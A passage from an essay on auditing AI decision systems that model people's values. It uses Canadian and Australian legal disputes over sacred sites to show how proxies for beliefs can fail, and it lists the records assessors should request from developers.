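A dispute in Canada shows several of these treatments applied to one spirit. The Ktunaxa, a First Nation, believe that Grizzly Bear Spirit lives in Qat'muk, an area of British Columbia where a company wanted to build a ski resort. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ktunaxa Nation v. British Columbia* (2017), the province tried to meet their spiritual concerns by protecting bear habitat. It excluded from the resort an area that grizzlies seemed more likely to visit, removed ski lifts on one side of the valley and promised to pursue a wildlife management area. The province was using bear habitat as a stand-in for the spirit, which the Ktunaxa rejected because they believed any permanent structure would drive the spirit away. The neighbouring Shuswap were satisfied with the changes and supported the resort, so a translation that one community accepts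 may fail for another.

Seven of the nine judges held that religious freedom protects holding and practising a belief but not the "object of beliefs". Their test for religious freedom therefore left out the spirit's presence, although they were defining a legal right and declined to assess the belief itself. The other two found that approving the resort infringed the Ktunaxa's religious freedom, but that the minister had balanced it reasonably against his public duties. They counted the loss but gave it too little weight to change the result. The Ktunaxa lost either way, like a villager whose weight is below 0.6. They later got what they wanted by other means, and the Nature Conservancy of Canada reports that in January 2020 they celebrated the end of development rights in the valley.

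Australian law comes closer to using the community's own model as the standard. The Minister for the Environment and Water's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Heritage Protection (Kings Plains) Declaration 2024* protected the headwaters of the Belubula River from a gold mine's waste dam. Under the governing Act, using an area in a way inconsistent with Aboriginal tradition counts as injuring it. The minister accepted that the place was connected to the Blue Banded Bee Dreaming, a Wiradjuri tradition about how features of the landscape there came to be. The mining company planned to rehabilitate the site, but she found that permanently moving the headwaters would disrupt that connection.

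She still asked for evidence of what the tradition contained, and she refused to protect ground where people had found stone tools, because nothing tied the tools to the tradition. In October 2026 a court overturned the declaration because of a failure in the process. Xinhua's *Australian court overturns gov't block on major gold mine* (2026) reports that the judge sent the matter back to the current minister without ruling on the merits of the heritage claim.

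### What to ask to see

An assessor who sees only a system's final recommendation can't tell which choices produced it. "No works, 1.6" looks the same whether the designers checked the stand-in with the villager or made it up. Someone judging a real system should ask the developers for:

- Everyone's variables in their own words, as recorded before any merging or translation, with a note of what happened to each one. The record should stay open. The Ktunaxa elder who had the revelation about permanent structures received it in 2004 but told nobody until 2009, because of ill health and the need for secrecy.
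- The probabilities behind each person's expected gains, and whose they are. The developers should run the decision again with the alternative set. In the valley, this switches the winner between the dam and no works.
- For every stand-in, the cases they used to test it and the person's answers, including cases like the pump, where the stand-in and the thing it replaces come apart.
- A list of the times the system returned no match. If it serves a large and varied population and the list is empty, it is probably forcing matches.
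- For a merged model, the causal arrows and probabilities attached to any variable that only a few people hold, since the variable can be there and have no effect.
- For a deliberated model, each person's private predictions before and after the discussion, and the names of any variables that disappeared.
- The weights, who chose them, and how far each could move before the recommendation changed.
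- Each person's score under each option, not just the total. The channels' 1.2 consists of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.
- The list of options, and who wrote it. If nobody had put no works on the list, the villager would have been indifferent between everything that remained, and the AI would have had no sign that she objected.

The developers could also run the system on a small invented case like this valley, where an assessor can check the sums by hand. Changing one setting at a time would show which settings affect the recommendation.
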